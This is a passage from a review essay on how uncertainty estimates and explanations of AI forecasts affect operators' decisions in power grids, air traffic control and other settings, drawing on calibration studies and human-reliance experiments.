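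*Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour, 2026) applied both SHAP and prediction intervals to a model that predicts storm-related power cuts in 2,491 US counties from AI weather forecasts. Adding data on soil, snow and trees improved the accuracy score by 17.5 percent one day ahead, but sending repair crews to the counties the model ranked highest would not have reached measurably more of the outages. This may be because much of what the new data added was a fixed description of each county. A quarter of the SHAP attribution went to tree cover, which hardly changes from year to year. No prediction interval could have shown this, though the study's intervals did reveal a separate problem involving hurricanes.

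### Is calibration enough?

Applied to a control room, London's view becomes an argument with two premises:

1. To use an output well, an operator needs to know only how far to trust it.
2. A calibrated model provides that information.

If both premises are true, the operator of a calibrated model needs nothing more than its uncertainty report. Distribution shift, repairs and accountability each challenge a different part of this argument.

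Calibrating a range on ordinary days doesn't make it reliable under distribution shift. If the range were reliable even on a very unusual day, an operator could hold enough reserve without knowing anything else. The outage intervals of Golkar and colleagues were meant to cover 90 percent of events and roughly did so overall, but they covered only 47.6 percent of tropical cyclone events. The researchers attribute the shortfall to a change in the mix of hazards between the calibration year and the test year. Calibrating each type of hazard separately fixed most of the shortfall and made the intervals only 11 percent wider. However, the records assign a hazard type after the event, so separate calibration can only diagnose the problem afterwards.

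Less dramatic shifts can also make uncertainty intervals unreliable. *Modular Foundation Models for Time-Series Perception in Digital Twins* (2026) describes a model that estimates a machine's temperature from other measurements. The model's 95 percent intervals covered 93.5 percent of readings on the unit that supplied the training data, but only 65 percent on another unit. In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), computer use rose partway through the records, and one model's 90 percent intervals then covered between 63.4 and 82.4 percent of outcomes, depending on the task. Continually correcting the intervals from recent errors restored coverage to 87 or 88 percent. This works for a data centre, where new measurements arrive every few minutes, but a hurricane may be over before enough errors have accumulated to correct the intervals.

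A mistake in the data can also make a calibration test misleading. Suppose a model predicts outages five days ahead using three days of rainfall. If a programmer matches the rainfall to the date of the outage instead of the date of the forecast, those three days fall after the forecast, and the inputs include part of the storm the model is supposed to predict. Golkar and colleagues made this mistake on purpose to measure its effect. Correcting it lowered the accuracy score by 42 to 53 percent for a model that used only land-surface data. A calibration test on the faulty records could still give excellent results, so somebody has to ask what each input means to find the mistake.

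**Repairs** make the first premise harder to defend. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to estimate carbon monoxide from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian street. They used readings from before December for training, then tested the models through the winter. From December to March, one method's 95 percent intervals contained the actual level in only 69 to 74 percent of hours each month, although nearly all the sensor readings were within the ranges seen earlier. Cold weather and sensor ageing had both changed how the sensor's signals related to the gas. Poor coverage shows that something is wrong, but not whether a technician should replace the sensor or retrain the model.

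A repaired model also has no track record, and a month of results may not reveal that its intervals are too narrow. Suppose its 90 percent intervals cover only 80 percent of days after the repair. There is still about a one-in-eight chance that they will cover at least 27 of the first 30 days, and a calibrated model would average 27. If the model were readable, an engineer could inspect the corrected weight on the day of the repair.

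Uncertainty reports and explanations are more evenly matched on accountability. After a blackout, an operator can reasonably point out that the model gave a probability of 90 percent and that such forecasts had come true 90 percent of the time. A doctor who prescribes a tested drug relies on the same kind of defence. But this calibration describes a large group of forecasts, and an inquiry is about one of them. Since a calibrated model is wrong in a tenth of these cases, a single failure could be either bad luck or a defect. If five of the last ten such forecasts for one substation were wrong, bad luck would be implausible (about 1 chance in 600), but investigators still wouldn't know whether a broken meter or the model was to blame.

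An uncertainty report is therefore enough for some of an operator's decisions, but not all. An engineer who uses a solar forecast to set reserve every half-hour soon sees the metered output, so she can notice drift quickly, and each mistake usually does little harm. London's comparison with aspirin works well here.

### A heatwave hotter than the training data

Suppose a region's demand models have learned from 500 summer days, none hotter than 38 °C, and tomorrow will reach 43 °C. The region can supply at most 48,000 megawatts. One model is readable:

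ŷ = 30,000 + 700 × (T − 20)

where T is the temperature. It forecasts 30,000 + 700 × 23 = 46,100 megawatts. Its typical error is 600 megawatts, and the textbook formula for the half-width of a 90 percent interval is

1.645 × 600 × √(1 + 1/n + (T − m)² / (n × s²))

where n is the number of days, m their average temperature and s the typical distance from that average. If m is 28 and s is 4, the half-width is 988 megawatts on an average day and 1,002 at 43 °C. The interval barely widens because the formula allows for an error in the slope of the line but assumes that the line continues.

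The other model is an ensemble of five neural networks. They forecast 43,000, 44,500, 46,000, 47,500 and 49,000 megawatts, and each estimates a random error of 600 megawatts. Adding the variance among the forecasts to the variance of the random error, as for the winter ensemble in the previous section, gives a total typical error of about 2,200 megawatts.

| | Readable model | Opaque ensemble |
|---|---|---|
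| Forecast (megawatts) | 46,100 | 46,000 |
| 90 percent interval | 45,100 to 47,100 | 42,400 to 49,600 |
| Implied chance of a shortage | about 0.1% | about 18% |
| What the operator can notice | Each degree adds 700 megawatts, however hot it is | The networks disagree much more than usual |
| What the operator can do | Try a different slope | Arrange more supply and postpone maintenance |

An operator who looked only at the readable model's interval would see no reason to act, but one who looked at the formula could question it. If most air conditioners are already running at full power at 38 °C, each further degree might add only 350 megawatts, for a forecast of 44,350. If several hot nights have left buildings warm, each degree might add 1,000, for a forecast of 47,600. With a typical error of 600, the second forecast implies about a one-in-four chance of a shortage, which would give the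 operator good reason to arrange more supply. But this depends on the operator knowing that the data stop at 38 °C and having time to consider how air conditioning affects demand above that temperature.

The ensemble prompts the operator to act but doesn't show why the networks disagree. The cause might be the heat or a failed humidity sensor. If the sensor has failed, a technician could fix it for less than the operator would spend on reserve. The operator can investigate a little by running the networks again at 38 °C. If they now agree, the heat was probably responsible.

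Operators can't count on an ensemble to disagree like this. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. In one, models trained on a power plant's output during cooler hours had to predict its output during the hottest quarter of hours. When test conditions differed this sharply from the training data, the 11 methods that always gave an interval covered between 40 and 75 percent of outcomes on average, against a 95 percent target. An ensemble of five networks covered 60 percent. Its intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, but they didn't widen enough. Outside their training data, such networks extrapolate in straight lines, which may or may not diverge.

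Methods based on decision trees often failed completely because a tree gives the same answer for every input beyond its last threshold. In one dataset, the models had to predict the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in training. They repeated the value they had learned for the most glazed buildings, and their intervals covered 2 to 4 percent of outcomes. The short trees that people can read have the same weakness. A tree whose highest temperature threshold is 35 °C would predict the same demand at 36 °C and 43 °C.

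These averages may be too pessimistic for grids. The typical error grew by a factor of only about 1.4 in the power-plant test, compared with about 70 in a test on yacht hulls at high speed. Still, Lawal and colleagues make a point that applies to any heatwave. Past data contain no information about errors in conditions that have never occurred. That information must come from physics or new measurements, or else the model should decline to predict. A readable model is useful here because an engineer can compare its slope with what people know about air conditioners.

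### Tracing uncertainty to its inputs

The operator in the heatwave needed to know whether the heat or a sensor had widened the interval. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, calculate this by dividing up the width of a conformal interval in the same way as Shapley values divide up a forecast. Suppose the half-width is 1,000 megawatts on a normal day, 3,000 with only the heat, 1,400 with only the faulty sensor, and 3,600 with both. Averaging over the two orders gives

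heat: (2,000 + 2,200) / 2 = 2,100

sensor: (400 + 600) / 2 = 500

The operator would learn that most of the extra 2,600 megawatts comes from the heat, which can't be fixed. Fixing the sensor would narrow the interval's half-width by 600 megawatts, slightly more than the share attributed to the sensor, because the two problems together add more uncertainty than the sum of what each would add alone.

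For models that output probabilities, Watson and colleagues divide up entropy instead, which is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. A forecast of 50 percent has an entropy of 1 bit, and one of 90 percent has about 0.47. To test the method, they trained models on four datasets, added a small amount of noise to one input in the test data, and checked which input received the blame for the extra uncertainty. The method correctly picked out the altered input. The noise rarely pushed it outside its normal range, so a simple range check would usually have missed the problem.

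The test imitates a noisy sensor fairly well, but many sensors fail by freezing at a plausible value. If the model remains confident when that happens, there is no extra uncertainty to trace. The method also has the usual difficulties of Shapley values, including the amount of computation required and the need to choose substitutes for missing inputs. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) adds that simple sensitivity analysis, which asks how uncertainty responds to each input, can't account for the combined effects of inputs. For example, an ensemble might agree about hot days and about public holidays but disagree about a hot public holiday.

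CLUE, a method that Bhatt and colleagues describe, is closer to a counterfactual. It searches for a similar case where the model's prediction would be more certain. For the heatwave, it might return the same day at 37 °C, which an operator could understand at a glance.

The reasons for a forecast and for its uncertainty are sometimes the same. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) examined a network that corrects gyroscope readings and estimates how uncertain each correction is. One axis of the gyroscope contributed most to both. An engineer who monitors that axis gains little from a separate explanation of the uncertainty. A grid operator who sets reserve in two neighbouring regions, however, needs to know whether large errors will occur in both at once. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive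 Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a way to attribute this kind of dependence to inputs, and its authors know of no earlier method that does so.

### Error bars on explanations

An explanation can be uncertain too, and one way to measure its uncertainty is to explain each member of an ensemble separately. In the heatwave, suppose the five networks start from the same baseline of 30,000 megawatts and attribute 13,000, 14,500, 16,000, 17,500 and 19,000 megawatts to the temperature, and nothing to the other inputs. The explanation is then "temperature adds 16,000 megawatts, give or take about 2,100".

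This error bar also explains the forecast's uncertainty, since the networks differ only in the share they give temperature. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) evaluates methods that use the variance of each input's share to explain uncertainty in this way. But if two inputs' shares rise and fall together across the networks, their separate variances do not add up to the variance of the forecast.

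Error bars can measure different things. *Explaining the Uncertain* (2023) compared two methods on a model of California house prices. BayesSHAP's error bars were the same size for every input because they show how precisely the computer has estimated the shares. GP-SHAP's varied between inputs because they show how uncertain the model is. A utility can shrink the first kind with more computing time, but shrinking the second mainly requires more data.

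Inaccurate measurements are another source of error. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) accounts for them by drawing many plausible values of a measurement, calculating the explanation for each and plotting the spread. In the readable heatwave model, if the thermometer were accurate to within 1 °C, temperature's contribution would be 16,100 megawatts, plus or minus 700.

*Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) compared four explanation methods on two datasets and found no strong correlation between the size of an input's contribution and its uncertainty. A chart without error bars can therefore mislead an operator into assuming that the largest contribution is also the most certain. Even a tiny error bar doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model, because a method can give the same unfaithful answer every time.

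### NIST's four principles

NIST combines explanations and uncertainty in a single definition. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should meet four principles:

- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful.** The intended audience can understand them.
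- **Explanation accuracy.** They correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident.

A system can reach its knowledge limits in two ways. In NIST's example, a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple, which is outside its purpose, should report that it found no bird. If it receives a picture of a bird that is too blurred to identify, it should report that the image quality is too low. A temperature of 43 °C is more like the first case if the developer declared a limit of 38 °C, and more like the second if nobody declared a limit but the networks' predictions disagree.

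The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is needed because the other three would count the readable demand model as fully explainable even on a day when its interval was far too narrow. The model gives a reason that anyone can understand and that describes exactly how it works. It fails the fourth principle because it keeps answering at 43 °C without a warning. The ensemble gives a warning, but NIST's definition requires an explainable system to supply an explanation, so a confidence estimate can't replace one.

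The definition also makes it harder to distinguish explaining why a system declined to answer from explaining how it produces its answers. Phillips and colleagues describe the message that there is no bird in the picture as "both an answer and an explanation". The message explains why the system declined, but not how it tells a sparrow from a finch. A supplier could offer clear messages of this kind and weak explanations of ordinary outputs, and a buyer who asked only whether the product was "explainable" might not notice. EASA's guidance carries a similar risk because it allows confidence checks to form part of an explanation. Utilities can avoid the problem by testing explanations and knowledge limits separately.

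The phrase "sufficiently confident" is also a problem, because the principle relies on the system's own confidence threshold and calibration isn't one of the four principles. A model that is wrongly confident during a heatwave would still meet that threshold.

NIST's wording also varies. The summary requires the system to operate only within its limits, while the fuller discussion requires it to identify cases outside them. The difference hardly matters for a bird classifier, but a control room needs some forecast of demand on the hottest day of the year. One of the methods that Lawal and colleagues tested can withhold a prediction, and it did so for 95 percent of the power plant's hottest hours. The caution was justified, since the method had no comparable past hours to learn from, and its intervals covered 93 percent of the outcomes it did predict. But as Lawal and colleagues point out,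 withholding a prediction passes the decision to someone else without reducing the uncertainty. A utility that buys such a model has to decide in advance who will forecast demand when the model gives no prediction.

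## What people do when given explanations and uncertainty

An explanation or uncertainty interval helps an operator only if it leads to better decisions. Researchers test this by giving people a model's advice, varying the explanation or interval that comes with it, and comparing their decisions.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. Researchers therefore count cases where people follow wrong advice (over-reliance) separately from cases where they reject right advice (under-reliance).

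Suppose a dispatcher chooses a remedy for each of 100 simulated overloads, then sees the model's recommendation and may switch to it. Both are right at first in 65 cases, and both choose the same wrong remedy in 7. Only the model is right in 20 cases, and only the dispatcher in 8. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures for such disagreements:

relative AI reliance = (switches to right advice) / (cases where only the advice was right)

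relative self-reliance = (right answers kept) / (cases where only the person was right)

If the dispatcher switches in 14 of the 20 cases and keeps the right answer in 6 of the 8, the scores are 70 and 75 percent. A cruder measure, the switch fraction, is the share of all disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer, here 16 out of 28. A dispatcher who switched in only 8 of the 20 cases and gave up the right answer in all 8 of the others would have the same switch fraction.

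A dispatcher can score well on both measures without improving on the model. Alone, the dispatcher is right in 73 cases and the model in 85. Together they are right in 65 + 14 + 6 = 85 cases, so the dispatcher's review adds nothing to the model's accuracy. When a person and a model together do better than either alone, researchers call it complementary performance.

When a model gives a forecast, people can also move their own estimate part of the way towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure of this called weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the initial gap between that estimate and the forecast. An operator who expects demand of 42,000 megawatts, sees a forecast of 44,000 and settles on 43,500 gives the advice a weight of 1,500 / 2,000 = 0.75. Whether that weight is appropriate depends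 on how accurate the model is compared with the operator.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for counting how often people follow an AI system's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. This is another reason to give little weight to the trust score that operators gave GridOptions.

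### A readable model and the mistakes people missed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs (floor area and bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw its weights and others saw only its output. On the apartments used to compare the groups, every version gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

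People who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at predicting its output. In Lipton's terms, they could simulate it. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight inputs followed theirs, even though the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who saw the model's weights could have worked this out, yet they corrected the estimate less than people who didn't see them. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where prices were closer to those in the rest of the United States.

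Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload led people who were busy with the weights to pay less attention to the apartment. The finding rests largely on one invented apartment, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The finding is also compatible with the experience of Con Edison's engineers, who used readable rankings to find bad data but were looking for it and had plenty of time.

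### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

By 2020, several experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) observed that in these experiments the model alone was more accurate than the person and the model together. People could therefore improve just by agreeing with the model more often, whether or not they understood it.

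To remove this shortcut, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the questions. Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument.

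On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence score, and 88 percent when an explanation was added. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over the recommendation and confidence score in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the model's mistakes there were obvious to most people.

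Unfaithful explanations can't be the whole reason, because explanations that a person had written or selected didn't help significantly either. People did like them, though. Among those judging beer reviews, 70 percent of people shown the best of these explanations found the assistance useful, compared with 57 percent of people shown only the confidence score. If a utility asked its operators whether they wanted explanations, they could therefore say yes enthusiastically even if the explanations wouldn't improve their decisions.

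Other formats can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people accepted more correct AI advice (higher relative AI reliance) when explanations contained examples than when they were based on features. But compared with no explanation, examples also led people to give up more of their own correct answers, lowering relative self-reliance by 1 to 25 percent.

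### People and models compared with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

(average score together − average score for comparison) / (standard deviation of scores)

with a correction for small samples. People with a model's help did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). If individual scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, −0.23 means a loss of about 2 points.

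The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the model, working together beat both (g = 0.46). When the model was better, adding a person made things worse (g = −0.54). Some individual experiments show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
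| Predicting a person's income group | 65% | 75% | 73% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. On average, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and the researchers recommended that others spend less effort on them. That advice may go too far, because the experiments varied so much that an average near zero could include both helpful and harmful explanations. That mix would fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only when people can use them to check the answer.

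### What newer experiments add

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using almost entirely different experiments. They had AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. The main finding was again that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

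In a change from the earlier finding, people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI's output came with an explanation. This is the strongest recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it comes from comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways. The explanations may also have helped only by making people agree with the AI more often. If the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that increases agreement will raise the person's accuracy, even if they also accept more of the AI's mistakes.

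*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in an experiment on pricing used cars. Adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

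Total appropriate reliance can rise even if nobody gets better at spotting mistakes. Suppose 80 percent of a model's advice is right, and an explanation makes people accept 5 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice. Appropriate reliance gains 0.8 × 5 = 4 points from the right advice and loses 0.2 × 5 = 1 point from the wrong advice, for a net rise of 3 points. That may be acceptable when people are making decisions about used cars, but in a control room the extra wrong advice they accept could include a mistake that causes a blackout.

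### Confidence scores

Confidence scores sometimes help people decide when to follow a model. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier studies in which confidence scores improved medical diagnoses, and a finding by Bhatt and colleagues that people decide better with an estimate and an interval than with the estimate alone. In the paper's own experiment, however, where people answered questions with AI help, confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched answers, and its effect varied considerably with the quality of the accompanying explanation.

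*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes why a confidence score can change people's behaviour without improving their decisions. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people sensibly accepted more recommendations when the model's confidence was high, but they struggled with the same cases as the model, so they had no better answers when they rejected its uncertain ones. In another experiment, hedged wording made people accept less advice overall without making them more accurate.

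An operator may be better off than these participants, because a control room has other sources of information. A low-confidence prediction is most useful when it prompts a check that the model couldn't make itself. If a model gives a switching plan a 55 percent chance of working, the dispatcher can test the plan in a simulator. If it gives a pump a 55 percent chance of failing, someone can listen to the bearing.

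### When prediction sets help

A model that diagnoses faults can give a set of possible faults instead of a single one. The conformal method described earlier for intervals also produces these sets, with a chosen probability that the set contains the true fault. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested conformal prediction sets on 450 people recruited online. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. In each task, one group had no help, another always saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw conformal sets, which varied in size. The top-three sets and the conformal sets contained the true answer about equally often.

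People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed sets of three answers in all three tasks. The advantage was greatest when the conformal set contained a single answer. In a follow-up on the emotion task, increasing the average conformal set size from 2.49 to 2.77 answers reduced accuracy from 59.1 to 56.9 percent, close to the 55.4 percent for fixed sets. Conformal sets didn't consistently save time.

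The model alone still did better than people with conformal sets in two of the three tasks. In the emotion task, its top guess was right 67.2 percent of the time, about 8 percentage points more than people achieved with the sets. Cresswell and colleagues also didn't show anyone a single answer with a confidence score, so their experiment doesn't compare sets with the display a utility probably already has.

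*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) compared prediction sets with a single answer. On easy images, sets were no better and sometimes worse. They gave some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small. This is encouraging for rare faults, but an overconfident model would also produce small sets on unfamiliar cases.

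*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the best way to use a prediction set isn't well defined. A set containing "bad bearing" and "misaligned shaft" could look the same whether the model gives them probabilities of 85 and 10 percent or 48 and 47. A maintenance planner with one spare crew would want to know which, and calibrated probabilities would show this.

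One solution is to make people choose from the prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76 percent of the time, and the model was right 84.8 percent of the time. People who had to choose from the set did better than those who could also choose a category outside it, across all the competitive settings of the method.

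Some people evidently chose an answer outside the set when they should have chosen one from it. Forcing them to choose from the set prevents this, but it also guarantees that they will be wrong whenever the set omits the true answer. A dispatcher who knows that a crew is working on a line needs to be able to reject every plan that puts power through it. Forced choice may suit a fault-sorting task where the model is clearly better than people, but it is a poor fit for an operator who has to answer for the decision.

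### MAHALO: working air traffic controllers

The studies so far tested mostly members of the public. MAHALO, a European research project, tested working air traffic controllers to find out whether software that recommends how to keep two aircraft apart should explain its recommendations or imitate the controller's own way of working. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two because of faulty data, leaving 32 with 4 to 36 years of experience.

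Each controller first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. The researchers then prepared advice in three styles. Personal advice imitated the controller's own recorded solutions, group advice imitated those of all the controllers, and optimised advice came from a separate program that ignored their preferences. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to supervise software that ran the sector and recommended a new heading for one aircraft whenever two were on course to meet.

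The display had three levels of transparency:

1. A line showing the recommended heading.
2. The line and a diagram of which headings and speeds would be safe.
3. The line, the diagram and a text giving the reason, including the distance the software wanted between the aircraft.

Every controller saw all nine combinations of style and transparency in two traffic situations. They could accept the advice, adjust it or choose another solution.

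The style of the advice affected the controllers' responses, but not always in the expected direction. In one Swedish situation, they agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice. In one Italian situation, they preferred the optimised advice even to advice modelled on themselves. This may be because the Italian optimised program acted early, with a target separation of about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft, while the Swedish one acted later, with a target of more than 10.

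The personal advice also imitated each controller imperfectly. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they built each personal model from patterns in how that controller had handled repeated conflicts. Many controllers hadn't solved the same conflict the same way each time.

Controllers accepted slightly less advice when they saw more information, but transparency had no significant overall effect. Westin and colleagues think the slight drop happened because the information let controllers compare the software's planned distance between aircraft with the distance they preferred. In one Italian situation with the fullest explanation, the median change to the planned distance was zero among controllers who usually kept aircraft about as far apart as the software did, and 2.57 nautical miles among the others.

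On this interpretation, the explanations worked because they told controllers what the software was trying to do, and controllers who disagreed acted accordingly. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should aim for informed decisions, not more acceptance. This is reasonable, but the study can't show whether decisions improved. Its seven measures included acceptance, agreement, workload and response time, but not how often controllers caught wrong advice. The user study of GridOptions didn't measure this either.

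The study was also small. The researchers analysed 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden separately, splitting them into groups of nine and seven respectively. A modest benefit of transparency could easily have gone undetected in groups this small, and with so many comparisons, some differences would reach significance by chance.

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the project's results into 20 guidelines. They recommend tailoring advice to the individual, which they expect to reduce the need for explanations. They think explanations are most valuable when the controller and the software disagree and the controller doesn't understand why. In an urgent situation, a controller may want any workable solution, and the intended distance between the aircraft would be enough information.

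Their case for personal advice is strongest where several solutions are equally safe, because an argument between the controller and the software then only wastes time. But software that copies a controller will also copy the controller's mistakes, and when both make the same mistake, no disagreement reveals it. In the example with 100 overloads, the model improved on the dispatcher only because it was right in 20 cases where the dispatcher was wrong. Cocchioni and colleagues accept that pure imitation could make the system worse, and recommend starting from the best solution and adjusting it to the controller's preferences where appropriate.

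Operators in factories and refineries often don't distinguish between a model and the method that explains it, according to the EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook based on eight industrial cases. They may therefore reject a correct alarm because its explanation looks silly, or accept a false alarm because its explanation looks sensible. The guidebook recommends evaluating the model and the explanation method separately, which is much easier for developers than for operators.

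### Are professionals less easily misled?

Experiments with beer reviews and apartment prices may have little relevance to control rooms. Online workers have minutes of practice and lose a few cents for a mistake, whereas operators have years of training, have information the model lacks, and are responsible for what happens. Operators should therefore be more motivated to check the model's advice and better able to recognise when it is wrong.

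A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but in their 2026 review online workers gained less from AI than other people did. Experiments on the public may therefore understate how much professionals can benefit.

Expertise doesn't reliably stop people from following wrong advice, though. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* cites work by Dratsch and colleagues showing that AI support can lower diagnostic accuracy even among experienced radiologists. Like operators, radiologists are trained, accountable and used to working with software.

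*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts images of blood cells with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. Despite seeing the score, the experts agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where its classification was wrong. Some of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, so the display was misleading in those cases. With only 30 responses, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25 to 58 percent, and the study had no comparison group without scores.

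Whether a person is better than the model at a task may matter more than the person's job title. The 2024 review found gains when people were better than the model and losses when they were worse. An experienced dispatcher may be better than a model at judging an unusual outage but worse at forecasting tomorrow's demand, so the same display could help with one task and harm the other. As models improve, people will be worse than the model at more tasks.

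Operators may also become less able to correct the model because they have less practice. Suppose a dispatcher used to resolve 200 overloads a year without help, and now does so only in the 10 cases where the model offers no plan. In the earlier example, the dispatcher knew the right answer in 8 of the 15 cases that the model got wrong. If lack of practice reduced this to 4, the dispatcher could correct at most 4 of the model's errors, even with perfect judgement about when to trust it. Most experiments are too short to detect such a decline, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

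### Remedies and the time they take

One common proposal is to have people decide for themselves before they see the advice. In the third experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated every apartment's price before they learned that a model existed. Those who then saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the first two experiments. The researchers suggest that people noticed the odd apartment because nothing had distracted them from it. But this experiment also used a different apartment order and a shorter practice phase, so the improvement may have had other causes.

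Their fourth experiment gives clearer evidence for an easier remedy. Some people saw a short note pointing out that an apartment had an unusual combination of features. Among them, those who saw the weights corrected the mistake about as well as those who saw a black box. In a control room, a detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply such notes, and operators could read each one in seconds. However, they would probably start to ignore the notes if only one alarm in 12 was real, as in the earlier example of an hourly detector.

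Deciding first belongs to a family of techniques called cognitive forcing, which make people think before they accept advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that these techniques can reduce over-reliance at the price of more under-reliance. The expected-loss calculation for explanations shows whether the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose again that 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, following a wrong one costs 100 and rejecting a right one costs 5. An operator who normally rejects 30 percent of the wrong recommendations and 5 percent of the right ones loses an average of

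0.05 × 0.7 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 5 = 3.74

Deciding first might raise these rates to 50 and 10 percent, for a loss of

0.05 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.98

The technique saves about 0.76 per recommendation. If missing a deadline also costs 100, this saving disappears once the extra time raises the chance of missing one by about 0.8 percentage points. A planner preparing tomorrow's switching has time to decide first, but a dispatcher who has five minutes and might need four of them to work out a remedy usually doesn't.

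Cocchioni and colleagues recommend the opposite order for air traffic control, giving advice before the controller decides. Once controllers have chosen a solution, different advice gives them a disagreement to resolve while the aircraft keep moving. The two recommendations suit different deadlines. A utility could also have operators decide first during training sessions, where delay does no harm and the practice helps preserve their skills.

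Bansal and colleagues adapted the explanation to the model's confidence. When its confidence was high, people saw reasons only for its answer. When its confidence was low, they also saw reasons for the alternative, much as Miller's Prudence would give. People agreed less often with the low-confidence recommendations, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer after doubting the model and catch the mistakes it made with high confidence.

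A more promising change is to divide the work between the person and the model. In the 2026 review, experiments that gave them different subtasks had better results than those that didn't, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the person and the model. This is again a comparison between experiments, so it can't prove that the division caused the improvement. But dividing the work suits problems like switching, where software can search thousands of arrangements and a dispatcher can check for a crew on the line or a shortage of reserves. Neither has to repeat the other's work, so the dispatcher has more of the five minutes left.

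## What must be understood when the model acts alone

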